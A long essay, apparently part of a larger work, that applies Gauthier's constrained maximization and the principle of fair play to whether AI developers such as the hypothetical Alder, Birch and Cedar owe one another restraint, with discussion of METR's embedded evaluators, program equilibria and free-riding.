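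The formula assumes that two constrained companies either recognise each other or both defect. In practice, one might recognise the other and wait, while the second fails to recognise the first and sells. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines the model to allow for this accidental exploitation. With Alder and Birch's payoffs, the refinement weakens Gauthier's case only a little, because a company equally likely to exploit or be exploited expects ½, more than the ⅓ it would get if both sold.

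Franssen also makes a deeper criticism, that the reasoning works only for a single actor joining a population of people who follow rules, and not for a population in which everybody is choosing rationally. Suppose p/q is 4. Constraint is then the better choice if more than a third of the others are constrained. If all the companies are choosing at once, each has to guess what the rest will do, and if they all expect too few to choose constraint, none will. The choice between dispositions is then itself an assurance game. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier decided in the 1990s that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point, and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game.

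Because there are only a few leading AI developers, it makes more sense to treat *r* as Alder's confidence, before looking at any evidence about Birch in particular, that Birch is a constrained maximizer.

### Fair terms and unfair partners

Suppose Birch offers to test its model for two weeks if Alder tests for fourteen weeks. Alder might still prefer this to a race with no testing. Gauthier calls a company broadly compliant if it would accept for that reason alone. A narrowly compliant company accepts only terms that are close to fair. Gauthier thought that rational people would be narrowly compliant, because rivals who know that a company will accept anything slightly better than a race will offer it no more than that.

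David Gauthier measured each side's concession as the share of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and he thought a fair deal should make the largest concession as small as possible. A deal in which Alder gives up 80 per cent of its possible gain and Birch gives up 10 per cent would fail this test if, under another deal, each would give up half.

On this view, Alder does nothing wrong by refusing to hold back for a rival it reasonably expects to defect. But it should remain ready to hold back with anyone who will do the same, including Birch if Birch reforms and Alder has good reason to believe it. In terms of the five effects a breach might have, Birch's defection suspends Alder's restraint towards Birch. A rival that rejects unfair terms and offers fair ones does not suspend Alder's restraint, because a constrained maximizer would also have rejected the unfair terms.

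But Alder has one model and one launch date, so it cannot wait with Cedar while it races against Birch. Uzan-Milofsky makes this objection with the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one competitor of cheating cannot take steroids against him alone. She thinks a single suspected cheat is enough to make the others cheat too. She also complains that Gauthier never explains how cooperators would exclude defectors from benefits such as a road or a lighthouse, or what excluding them would cost.

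How serious this is depends on how much of the benefit of cooperation is lost when one party defects. A single doped runner can take the gold medal from everyone else. In the three-company example, though, Alder and Cedar still gained by waiting while Birch sold. A constrained Alder would then have reason to keep waiting with Cedar, unless Birch's head start won it most of the market. The cooperating companies could also withhold some things from Birch, such as unpublished safety research or early warnings about attacks on their systems. But withholding a safety warning may endanger the public, and jointly refusing to deal with a competitor can break antitrust law.

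### Does a good disposition justify a costly act?

Suppose Birch has trusted Alder and completed its eight weeks, and it is now Alder's turn to wait. Alder has already received every benefit its disposition will bring, and it would make more money by selling now. Why is it still rational for Alder to wait?

Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber cannot influence him with threats. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Being constrained might likewise be a good state to be in that sometimes produces bad decisions. Holly Smith made a similar objection to Gauthier in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991).

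Gauthier argued in 1986 that if a disposition serves someone's interests best, the choices that express it are rational too, which is close to what his critics deny. If Alder cannot reverse its disposition, that explains why it waits but doesn't show that waiting is rational. If it can, the argument gives Alder no reason not to do so as soon as Birch has finished. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier offered a better test, which is whether someone can expect to do better by giving an assurance and keeping it than by giving none. Alder passes because joint waiting is better for it than the race that would otherwise have happened. This shows that Alder doesn't lose by being trustworthy, but not that it couldn't gain even more by cheating on the last day, so anyone who judges acts one at a time will remain unconvinced.

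Companies have a way round the problem that individuals mostly lack. Alder's directors can sign contracts with penalties, give an outside body a veto, or announce the date so widely that changing it would be humiliating. These measures give the directors more to lose by breaking their commitment, which is Hobbes's solution on a small scale. Without them, a company's disposition to hold back may last only as long as its managers want it to. Anthropic's early commitment to pause, for example, lasted only until February 2026.

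### Why not just look trustworthy?

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (1989), argued that if appearances bring the benefits of cooperation, a good deceiver may do better than someone who is really constrained. The formula shows roughly how good the deceiver has to be. Suppose half the population is constrained, *p* is 0.8, and *q* is 0.2 for an average straightforward maximizer. A constrained company then expects about 0.43, and a straightforward one does better if it can fool its partners more than 30 per cent of the time.

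Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at detecting fakes. But fakers have just as good a reason to get better at faking, and Uzan-Milofsky notes that Gauthier says little about whether people can detect fakes or how they could learn to. A more promising reply for AI developers is that a company has thousands of employees, any of whom might talk, so keeping up a pretence in front of them is harder than keeping a private intention secret. The pretence is easier to keep up if only a few people know what the company is really training.

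### People with nothing to offer

A constrained maximizer cooperates because cooperation benefits it, so it has no such reason to consider people who can neither help nor hinder it. These include most of the people a pathogen might kill in a country where Alder has no customers.

Gauthier does give them some protection through a principle adapted from John Locke, which prohibits worsening other people's situation except where necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, stresses that worsening someone's situation differs from failing to better it. Worsening it means leaving them worse off than they would have been in one's absence. If a terrorist kills a stranger with instructions he could only have got from Alder's model, Alder has worsened her situation, because she would have been better off had Alder never existed. Alder does not worsen her situation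 if it merely declines to fund outbreak detection in her country.

The exception is a weak point, since a company losing sales will say that waiting worsens its own position. It also matters a great deal whether Birch's model would have supplied the same instructions anyway. So although outsiders do count for something under the principle, it protects them less than most people think they deserve. Constrained maximization is better at explaining what Alder and Birch have reason to do for each other.

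### How translucent are AI developers?

A developer can raise *p* by giving others recognisable evidence of real restraint. Evidence that exposes false restraint lowers *q*. The most ambitious attempt to do both is the scheme for embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls it the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He wants the evaluators to check training processes as well as finished models, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

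The first evaluators at Anthropic came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

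That is much better evidence than a press release, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a company that wanted to deceive its rivals would choose a lenient one. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his own audits of large organisations, he has seen two auditors find real problems wherever they had time to look and miss the rest. If Krell is right, a clean report from METR should raise a rival's confidence only about the areas METR examined. Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

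METR had already begun a separate investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the report.

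Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a difficulty for the whole approach, because a developer that explains how fast it is moving, and why, may speed up the race it wants to slow, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizers lose nothing by making their intentions easier to see. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, rivals have to take those on trust.

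The investigation also showed that public behaviour can mislead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models METR studied were unreleased, and that Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic had not promised to stop training and it let METR study the models, so none of this shows that it deceived anybody. But a rival that judged restraint by release dates could mistake a racing company for a restrained one, which is the error that *q* measures. Fudenberg and Koh's hidden capabilities pose the same danger.

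Outside review of risk reports helps less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report, but it has the lowest of three levels of access. NDTV says reviewers at that level need the company's approval to publish. Such a review gives a careful developer a credible reader, but a careless developer can still write a good report and choose what the reviewer sees. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too.

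Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, may well be genuine, but a rival would struggle to confirm it. The same is true of its 14-day rule. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei, in his November essay, does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as capabilities research and what is exempt as safety work. Evaluators could more easily confirm Anthropic's security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters.

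| Source of evidence | Effect on p | Effect on q |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Raise it, by giving an honest developer a witness | Lower it, if the developer cannot choose a lenient team or keep it from what matters |
| Outside review of risk reports | Raises it slightly | Hardly changes it |
| Disclosure of unreleased models to evaluators | Raises it somewhat | Lowers it most, because hidden training is the easiest way to fake restraint |
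| Audited dates and usage logs for the delay and the 14-day rule | Raise it most, by making real restraint recognisable | Lower it for those promises only |

Suppose, for illustration, that public statements alone give a *p* of 0.5 and a *q* of 0.4. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then 1.25, far below the 3 that Alder needs if it thinks Birch is as likely to be constrained as not. If evaluators reduced *q* to 0.1 without changing *p*, the ratio would rise to 5. Catching fakes can therefore raise the ratio enough, even if honest companies still fail to recognise each other half the time.

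Better evidence can also lower *r*. A rival that read METR's findings might lower its estimate of Anthropic's restraint. Translucency makes constraint advantageous only if other companies are constrained too.

### When both pledges are kept and nobody waits

Even two constrained companies that recognise each other perfectly face a further problem. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise, "I will wait if you wait."

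| What happens | Alder's promise | Birch's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Kept | Kept |
| Only Alder waits | Kept | Broken |
| Only Birch waits | Broken | Kept |
| Neither waits | Kept | Kept |

If neither company waits, neither promise requires anything, so both can truthfully say they have kept their word. They need more than good faith to move from the bottom row to the top.

Published policies can produce the same result. Suppose Birch copied Anthropic's policy, and both companies had highly capable models, but neither had a clear lead or could show that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Neither company's commitments to delay would apply, because each commitment depends on a lead or on the strength of the other company's safeguards. Two companies with OpenAI's policy would not have this problem, because a company using its exception must keep its safeguards more protective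 than its rival's, and they could not both meet that condition.

If two companies have each promised to wait if the other does, either can start by waiting first, since the other must then wait too or break its promise. But waiting first is risky, and companies make conditional promises to avoid that risk. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes Anthropic's aim in June 2026 as the option of a slowdown that would be verifiable and coordinated across laboratories and countries. Such coordination could set a common starting date, which a conditional promise alone does not.

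Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. His example, which others had discovered earlier, is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The condition is not circular, because it depends on the other program's code, which each program can check before either acts.

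Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. They object that it defects against any program written even slightly differently, however cooperative. Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots seem to be stuck in the same circle as Alder and Birch, but they cooperate. The argument runs as follows:

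1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and so cooperate.
3. The formal system in which they search can follow this reasoning, so it proves that *if* their cooperation is provable, they cooperate.
4. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 says that whenever such a system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", it also proves the statement.
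5. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBot's rule favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which looked equally consistent, because FairBot acts on a proof that the other program will cooperate. If two programs instead cooperated unless they could prove that the other would defect, the same theorem would lead both to defect.

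Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots cooperate if they have enough capacity, but both defect if they have too little to complete any proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that by September 2026 researchers had also checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

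FairBot resembles a constrained maximizer, since it cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and nobody can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues consider it wasteful that FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. They propose PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects, and which therefore exploits unconditional cooperators. To defend this, they ask whether someone with a cold should infect his friends in return for the virus not making him sicker. But a company that has promised the public it will wait whatever its rivals do bears little resemblance to a virus, and a rival that took advantage of its patience would be the kind of partner that Gauthier's constrained maximizers avoid.

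Barasz and colleagues say that governments and corporations may resemble their programs more than individual people do, but that the results would not apply to them straightforwardly. Alder cannot read Birch's intentions as code, and Birch's board can rewrite its policy next month. The more modest lesson is that a conditional promise works better if both sides can check its condition before either has to wait. Alder could promise to wait from 1 March if Birch has published a matching promise by then. Once both have published, both conditions hold and both companies must wait. If they insisted on identical wording, they would have CliqueBot's problem, and a disagreement over whether the test should last seven weeks or eight could leave both free to sell. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on the minimum a matching promise must contain, if antitrust law permits that discussion.

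## When does fair play require a developer to do its share?

A constrained maximizer waits with its rivals because it expects to gain from being the kind of company that waits. Under fair play, Alder should wait because it has benefited from other companies' sacrifices and owes them the same in return. That reason would hold even if Alder could sell early without anyone noticing.

Hart set out the idea in 1955 under the name "mutuality of restrictions". When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept the rules have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares this with the fuller version that Rawls published in 1964. For Rawls, a person has a duty to do his part when five conditions hold:

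1. The scheme of cooperation is just and benefits everyone in it.
2. Its benefits depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating.
3. Cooperating costs each person something, or at least limits his freedom.
4. Someone who doesn't cooperate can still share the benefits if the others carry on.
5. The person has accepted the benefits.

Both philosophers thought such duties could arise without a promise, so Alder could owe Cedar eight weeks of waiting without having promised to wait. Two of the conditions, justice and acceptance, are controversial enough to need their own sections. Hart included neither and required only that a person benefit.

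### What is wrong with a free ride that hurts nobody?

Most people think it is wrong to dodge the fare on a half-empty bus, even though carrying one more passenger costs nothing. Perhaps this is because free riding tends to do harm, since the more people stop paying, the more the rest have to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in a large group, one free-rider adds very little to the expected harm, and that many innocent acts also carry a small risk of harm.

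Cullity argues that a fare-dodger acts wrongly because she depends on other people's willingness to pay for the buses but is unwilling to pay herself. She gives herself a privilege that the others must do without if there are to be any buses. Cullity reaches this conclusion by removing other features of her conduct one at a time. The wrong doesn't require deception, since a passenger who openly refuses to pay is still being unfair. It doesn't require planning either, since she might board expecting to pay a conductor and decide to keep her money when none appears.

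She might answer that she would be happy for everyone to ride free. Cullity considers that preference irrational, because if everyone acted on it there would be no bus to ride. Birch could likewise say that it would be happy for everyone to sell early, but if it values the protection more than what it would lose by waiting, that outcome would leave it worse off. Announcing its refusal in advance would not help Birch either. It would be honest with Alder, but it would still be relying on a sacrifice that it refuses to make.

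The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that people owe a duty of fair play to the others who cooperate, because that cooperation makes the benefits possible. The companies that are waiting are therefore the ones who can complain that Birch is being unfair. Cullity is more cautious than Hart. His principle specifies when refusing to contribute is unfair, but leaves open whether the contributors have a right to demand a contribution.

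### Does restraint among developers fit the conditions?

Whether developers benefit one another by holding back depends on how large the risk is. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. If such firms held back for the public's sake, neither would benefit on balance from the other's restraint, so they would owe each other nothing under fair play.

Cullity also counts only the benefits that participants are trying to produce. Suppose fishermen cooperate to clean up a lake, and one of them finds treasure inside a newly healthy fish. The treasure doesn't affect what he owes the others. Likewise, the customers Birch wins while Alder waits don't affect what Birch owes. Alder may resent losing them, but if Birch owes anything, it is for the lower risk.

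Restraint also has to involve a real sacrifice. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, explains that if participants sacrifice nothing, beneficiaries owe them nothing as a matter of fairness. A company that waits because its chips are late has sacrificed nothing. Rivals could owe OpenAI something for its security work in 2026 only to the extent that the work went beyond what OpenAI needed for itself.

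The condition that free-riding must be possible is easy to meet, because nobody can stop Birch from benefiting from the lower risk. The condition that the benefit must depend on nearly everyone cooperating is harder to meet, since the leading developers might achieve a good deal without the rest. Simmons thinks Rawls should have left this condition out. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. The rule is wasteful, but Simmons thinks a member who breaks it while the others follow it acts just as unfairly as if a few people watering would lower the pressure.

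Simmons uses the example against M. B. E. Smith, who argued in 1973 that breaking the rules of a scheme is unfair only if it deprives another participant of some benefit. If Smith were right, Birch could excuse itself by showing that its rivals' restraint was enough without its own. Simmons's position is stronger, because the other members could say the same about themselves.

### Is there a scheme at all?

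On three streets, nobody waters the lawn in the evening. On the first, everyone happens to be on holiday. On the second, each resident has put a note in the window promising not to water. On the third, a residents' association has banned evening watering. Someone who turns on a sprinkler on the first street breaks no rule and takes advantage of nobody's sacrifice, while someone who does so on the third breaks a rule that the neighbours are keeping. The second street is harder to classify.

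Tosi gives two requirements for a rule. People must think they ought to follow it, so that a breach is grounds for criticism and not just a surprising break in a pattern. They must also recognise that it exists, either because they practise it or because it is valid under a system for making rules, as a statute is. The restraint that AI companies showed in 2026 includes examples of mere patterns, rules that exist through practice, and rules that are valid under such a system.

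| Kind of case | Example from 2026 | If one company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of conduct | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September; Anthropic put off its next big training run in November | It would break no rule that it shared with the other |
| Matching pledges | Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it | It would break its own pledge, and might also wrong the other company |
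| Shared rules | Six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | The other signatories could complain that it had broken a rule they were keeping |

Each company chose the dates of its pause for its own reasons. OpenAI's November request for shared standards suggests that it did not think developers had adequate standards for slowing down. If Google kept training throughout, that was not unfair to OpenAI or Anthropic.

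Using embedded evaluators could become a cooperative scheme. One sign would be companies starting to criticise any company that dropped out for letting the others down, as well as for breaking its word to the public. Simmons sees no good reason to require rules fixed in advance if the enterprise assigns its burdens fairly, so he might recognise the matching pledges as a scheme sooner than Tosi would. But even he expects people to cooperate rather than just behave alike.

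The accord is the clearest scheme of the three, but it does not require anyone to slow down. A signatory could be accused of unfairness if it skipped its audits while relying on the others to undergo theirs, but not if it started a training run early. At the end of 2026, then, fair play could require a developer to accept auditors, but any duty to pace its work had to come mainly from other principles.

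### When four out of six are enough

Suppose six companies, including Alder, Birch and Cedar, adopt a shared rule. Each has a model with dangerous biological capabilities and must wait eight weeks before selling it. A government agency can monitor the customers of two such models for signs of misuse, but not three. People are therefore safe if at least four of the six companies wait. More generally, the benefit requires at least *k* of *n* developers to follow the rule, and here *n* is 6 and *k* is 4.

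Let the protection be worth 5 to each company, and let waiting cost 2.

| Companies waiting | Payoff to each company that waits | Payoff to each company that sells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If Birch alone sells, five companies are still waiting and the protection is as good as before. The other four are doing what they did for Alder last week, and Alder still gains more from their waiting than it loses by waiting itself. So Birch's defection doesn't change what Alder owes them.

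A second departure would do no damage either, whether it came from Alder, Cedar or one of the other three. But if they all left for that reason, the protection would disappear. By leaving, Alder would be claiming a privilege that it needs the others to forgo, which is what Cullity objects to in the fare-dodger.

Once two companies have left, protection depends on all four that remain. Each now has a selfish reason to stay as well as a fair one, because leaving would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 0. If one leaves anyway, the other three lose 2 each and get no protection. The company that left is not free-riding, since there is no longer any protection to benefit from, but it has made the other three worse off than if nobody had ever waited.

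From then on, the three no longer benefit from one another's waiting, so fair play no longer requires them to wait. But their duty is only suspended, because if a fourth company rejoined them, each of the four would again benefit from the others' waiting and owe its share.

Real developers would not know *k* exactly. Suppose five companies are waiting, and Alder thinks *k* is equally likely to be 4 or 5. If Alder leaves, it has an even chance of destroying a protection worth 5 to each of the others, which is an expected loss of 2.5 for each. Alder's own expected payoff also falls from 3 to 2.5. A developer that says the scheme will survive without it should therefore be able to explain how it knows.

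Takikawa (2012), in *Free Riders Play Fair*, draws a more permissive conclusion from a similar game. Three people are in a boat that needs two rowers. If two row, they get 2 each and their passenger gets 6. If all three row, each gets 3. The total is 10 with a passenger and 9 without, so Takikawa sees no reason to make the third person row. The passenger's free ride is fair if the three chose him by a fair procedure such as a lottery or taking turns, as when a country drafts only some of its citizens by lot. Takikawa concludes that ordinary free-riders do wrong by breaking a rule without such a procedure to justify it, not by being unfair.

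The six companies could also take turns selling early, with a different pair doing so in each of three rounds of waiting. Each company would then get 3 twice and 5 once, for a total of 11, compared with 9 if all six waited every time. Antitrust law might well forbid competitors to agree on such a schedule. If it were legal, the companies would have a good reason to change their rule. But this does not excuse Birch, which left because it wanted to rather than because its turn had come.

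Takikawa also thinks that being the first to take a free ride can sometimes make it fair. Among AI developers, that would reward whichever company first refused to do its share. His distinction between breaking a rule and being unfair is also doubtful, at least when others are keeping the rule. As Tosi puts it, playing fair with others means treating oneself as equally subject to the same rules.

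### When every company's restraint adds something

Many safety benefits have no threshold. In the first prisoner's dilemma, each company that waited gave every company, including itself, a benefit of 2 and gave up 3. If *m* of the six wait, each of those *m* gets 2*m* − 3, which is 9 when all six wait, 7 when five do, and still 1 when only two do. Each defection lowers every other company's payoff by 2.

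We may be able to derive the number of defections that ends Alder's duty from Cullity's principle, though not from the level of protection. The principle requires that participation be a net benefit to the person who owes a share. Suppose that every company that sells also takes customers worth 1 from each company that waits. A waiting company's payoff is then 2*m* − 3 − (6 − *m*), or 3*m* − 9. For a small company whose cost of waiting is 7 instead of 3, the payoff is 3*m* − 13.

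| Companies waiting | Payoff to most waiting companies | Payoff to a small waiting company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 |

Suppose one of the six companies is small and two of the larger ones defect. The small company is then worse off than it would be in a free-for-all, so it no longer owes a share. If it defects too, the remaining three each get 0, which is no better than a free-for-all. They could prevent this by each giving the small company 0.5, which would leave it with 0.5 and each of them with 2.5.

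Fair play can therefore stop binding a waiting company, depending on its own losses. Alder knows its losses better than anyone else and has a motive to exaggerate them, so the others may reasonably ask for evidence.

Birch's defection makes the scheme less valuable, but it does not entitle Alder to shorten its own test. Simmons finds it fair that people's burdens should match their shares of the benefits. Alder and Cedar lose equally from the defection, so it gives Alder no reason to do less than Cedar. Tosi holds that the only fair return is to follow the rules of the scheme, which means that Alder cannot decide alone that five weeks is enough. The companies that are still waiting would have to shorten the test together. If OpenAI belonged to a scheme with shared rules about safeguards, fair play would not support its exception for careless rivals unless the rules allowed it.

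Partial compliance can also make a scheme look better than it is. Cullity imagines fishermen who agree to stop putting a substance into their lake. Only some stop, and the fish recover. But the fish need a little of the substance, and would all have died if everyone had stopped. A fisherman who goes on using it can fairly say that he owes more to the others who broke the rule than to those who complied.

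Suppose six developers agree to withhold every model that can find security flaws, but two of them sell such models anyway, and hospitals use them to repair their systems before anyone attacks. If the hospitals are safe only because of those sales, the agreement required too much restraint, and a developer that ignores it is not free-riding on the four that comply. But a seller would need evidence that its sales had made people safer, and the absence of a disaster would not be enough.

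### What a defector loses

Hart holds that only people who have restrained themselves when the rules required it have a right to others' restraint. Once Birch starts selling, it therefore cannot complain if Alder does too. But Alder still has a duty to the companies that are waiting, so they can complain if it sells, and only they could excuse it from that duty.

Alder can't protect Cedar without also protecting Birch, so Birch keeps receiving a benefit it has no right to. People hate this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they don't want others to take advantage of them, even when they would gain more than they gave up. If the five waiting companies in the four-out-of-six example all quit in protest, each would give up 3 to deprive Birch of 5.

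The five may criticise Birch, but Cullity denies that they may use force against it. If everyone enforced their own complaints of unfairness, nearly everybody would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. People who enforced their own complaints anyway would be taking a privilege while relying on others not to take it, and so would commit the same fault they were complaining about. Alder therefore may not break into Birch's systems to disable its model. But it can ask for a law, and Cullity accepts that a coercive scheme may fairly use its prescribed penalties if it meets his other conditions.

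### Who has to go first?

Fair play cannot get the scheme started, because waiting protects no one until four of the six companies do it. The first four therefore have no benefit to repay when they join. The fifth and sixth do, because the scheme already protects them, so fair play can bring them in. It can also give the first four a reason to carry on once the protection exists. The fourth company at least gains by joining, because that creates the protection, but the first three have to hope that enough others will follow.

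Takikawa reports that in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls stopped using fair play to explain why citizens in general should obey the law. One reason was that fair play would oblige them to obey only when almost everyone else did, which makes the assurance problem worse. Rawls relied instead on a natural duty of justice, which people have whether or not they have accepted any benefits.

A developer that goes first for its own reasons does not automatically oblige the others to reciprocate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone who stops to enjoy a street musician's playing has no obligation to give anything. Tosi agrees, because other people's actions benefit us all the time, and fair play covers only the benefits of a cooperative scheme with rules. On that view, Anthropic's six-week delay did not oblige Google to match it. At most, Google owed the kind of gratitude that Hobbes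 describes.

Companies would avoid the problem if they promised to start waiting on the same date. On the first day, each would wait only because it had promised to. After a week, each would have a second reason to continue, because the others' restraint would have protected it. If Birch then found that the agreement was too loosely worded to bind it, the others could still point out that they had all followed the same rule for a week and that Birch had been safer as a result.

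## Can a developer owe a share to a safety scheme it never asked for?

Suppose Birch never promised anything. Alder, Cedar and three other companies adopted the eight-week test among themselves and have kept to it for a year. They write to Birch, pointing out that their waiting has made Birch safer, and ask it to wait too. Birch replies that it is glad to be safer but never asked for the favour.

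On Hart's version of fair play, Birch owes a share because it has benefited. On Rawls's version, it must also have accepted the benefit. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, held a view on which Birch would owe nothing unless it had agreed to take part. He gives several objections to fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and a reply to one may not answer the others.

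### The neighbours' loudspeakers

Nozick thinks other people can't oblige you to contribute to a programme just by starting it, even if you enjoy it. In his example, some of your neighbours find a public address system and assign you and the 364 other adults one day a year each to entertain the neighbourhood by playing records, reading the news and telling stories. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and enjoyed it, but Nozick thinks you do not have to take your turn. He adds that you sometimes can't avoid benefiting from a scheme. If the neighbours take turns sweeping the street, someone who refuses to sweep still benefits when he walks along it, and Nozick asks whether he must "imagine dirt" to avoid doing so.

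You might also refuse because a year of broadcasts may be worth less to you than the day you would give up. Nozick therefore says that fair play must at least require each person's benefit to outweigh the burden of his share. Even then, you might prefer the broadcasts to an idle day but not to a day's hiking. You might barely benefit overall, while neighbours who treasure the broadcasts do no more work than you. Or you might want a different scheme, with readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, and fear that joining this one would make it harder to change.

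Nozick argues that someone who throws books into people's houses may not then take money for them, even from a householder who has nothing better to spend it on. His objection therefore does not depend on how much the householder gives up by paying. The thrower's claim to payment is even weaker if he throws the books for exercise. Birch could say something similar about restraint that developers practise partly for their own sake.

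Finally, Nozick denies that an obligation always comes with a right to enforce it. Suppose Cedar promises never to force Alder to do anything, and Alder then promises Cedar that it will wait. Alder is obliged to wait, but Cedar has no right to force it to. So even if Birch owes a share, the other companies need a further argument before they may compel it to contribute.

### Did Birch accept the protection?

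Simmons agrees that the neighbour owes nothing for the broadcasts, but thinks this is because he never accepted them. Receiving a benefit isn't enough to create an obligation. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say that he accepted the benefit.

Accepting a scheme's benefits is different from consenting to the scheme. Simmons illustrates this with a neighbourhood that votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it, announces that he wants nothing to do with it and pays nothing. Once the well is finished, he goes there every night and takes water home. He clearly refused his consent, but he still owes a share because he went out of his way to get the water.

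Simmons calls well water a readily available benefit, one that people can easily avoid. He contrasts it with open benefits, such as police patrols, which people can avoid only by changing how or where they live. To accept an open benefit, people must take it willingly and knowingly. They must not regard it as forced on them or as not worth the contribution expected in return, and they must understand that a cooperative scheme produces it.

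Protection from a pandemic is an extreme case of an open benefit, since Birch's staff could not escape it even by emigrating. After the letter, Birch also knows where the protection comes from. Whether Birch takes it willingly depends on whether it thinks the protection is worth eight weeks. Simmons imagines a tenant called Willie, who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. Simmons thinks the neighbours are wrong to call Willie a free-rider, because he owes no more than a travelling salesman who enjoys the same streets all day.

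In the original prisoner's dilemma, Birch got 1 if both companies waited and 0 if neither did. It would most like to be protected without waiting itself, but it would rather wait than go without protection. In this it may differ from Willie, who would rather go without. So under Simmons's condition, a developer that never sought protection can still owe a share if it thinks the protection is worth its share of the burden, but not if it sincerely prefers a free-for-all.

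Under this condition, though, Birch's directors owe nothing if they take care never to learn what the other companies' waiting does for them, because they do not take the benefit knowingly. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, avoids this problem by separating whether an act is wrong from whether the person is to blame. Someone who takes a car without permission wrongs its owner, whatever the taker intends. Similarly, Birch could be exploiting the other companies without meaning to, and its ignorance would at most reduce the blame.

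Arneson also argues that exploitation can be passive. If robbers force open a till and the money flies into a bystander's lap, he does wrong by keeping it, though he did nothing to get it. A person can therefore acquire a duty without seeking a benefit, but the comparison with Birch is imperfect. The bystander can return the money and be no worse off than before, while Birch cannot give back its safety and would have to pay for it in lost sales.

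### Goods that everyone needs

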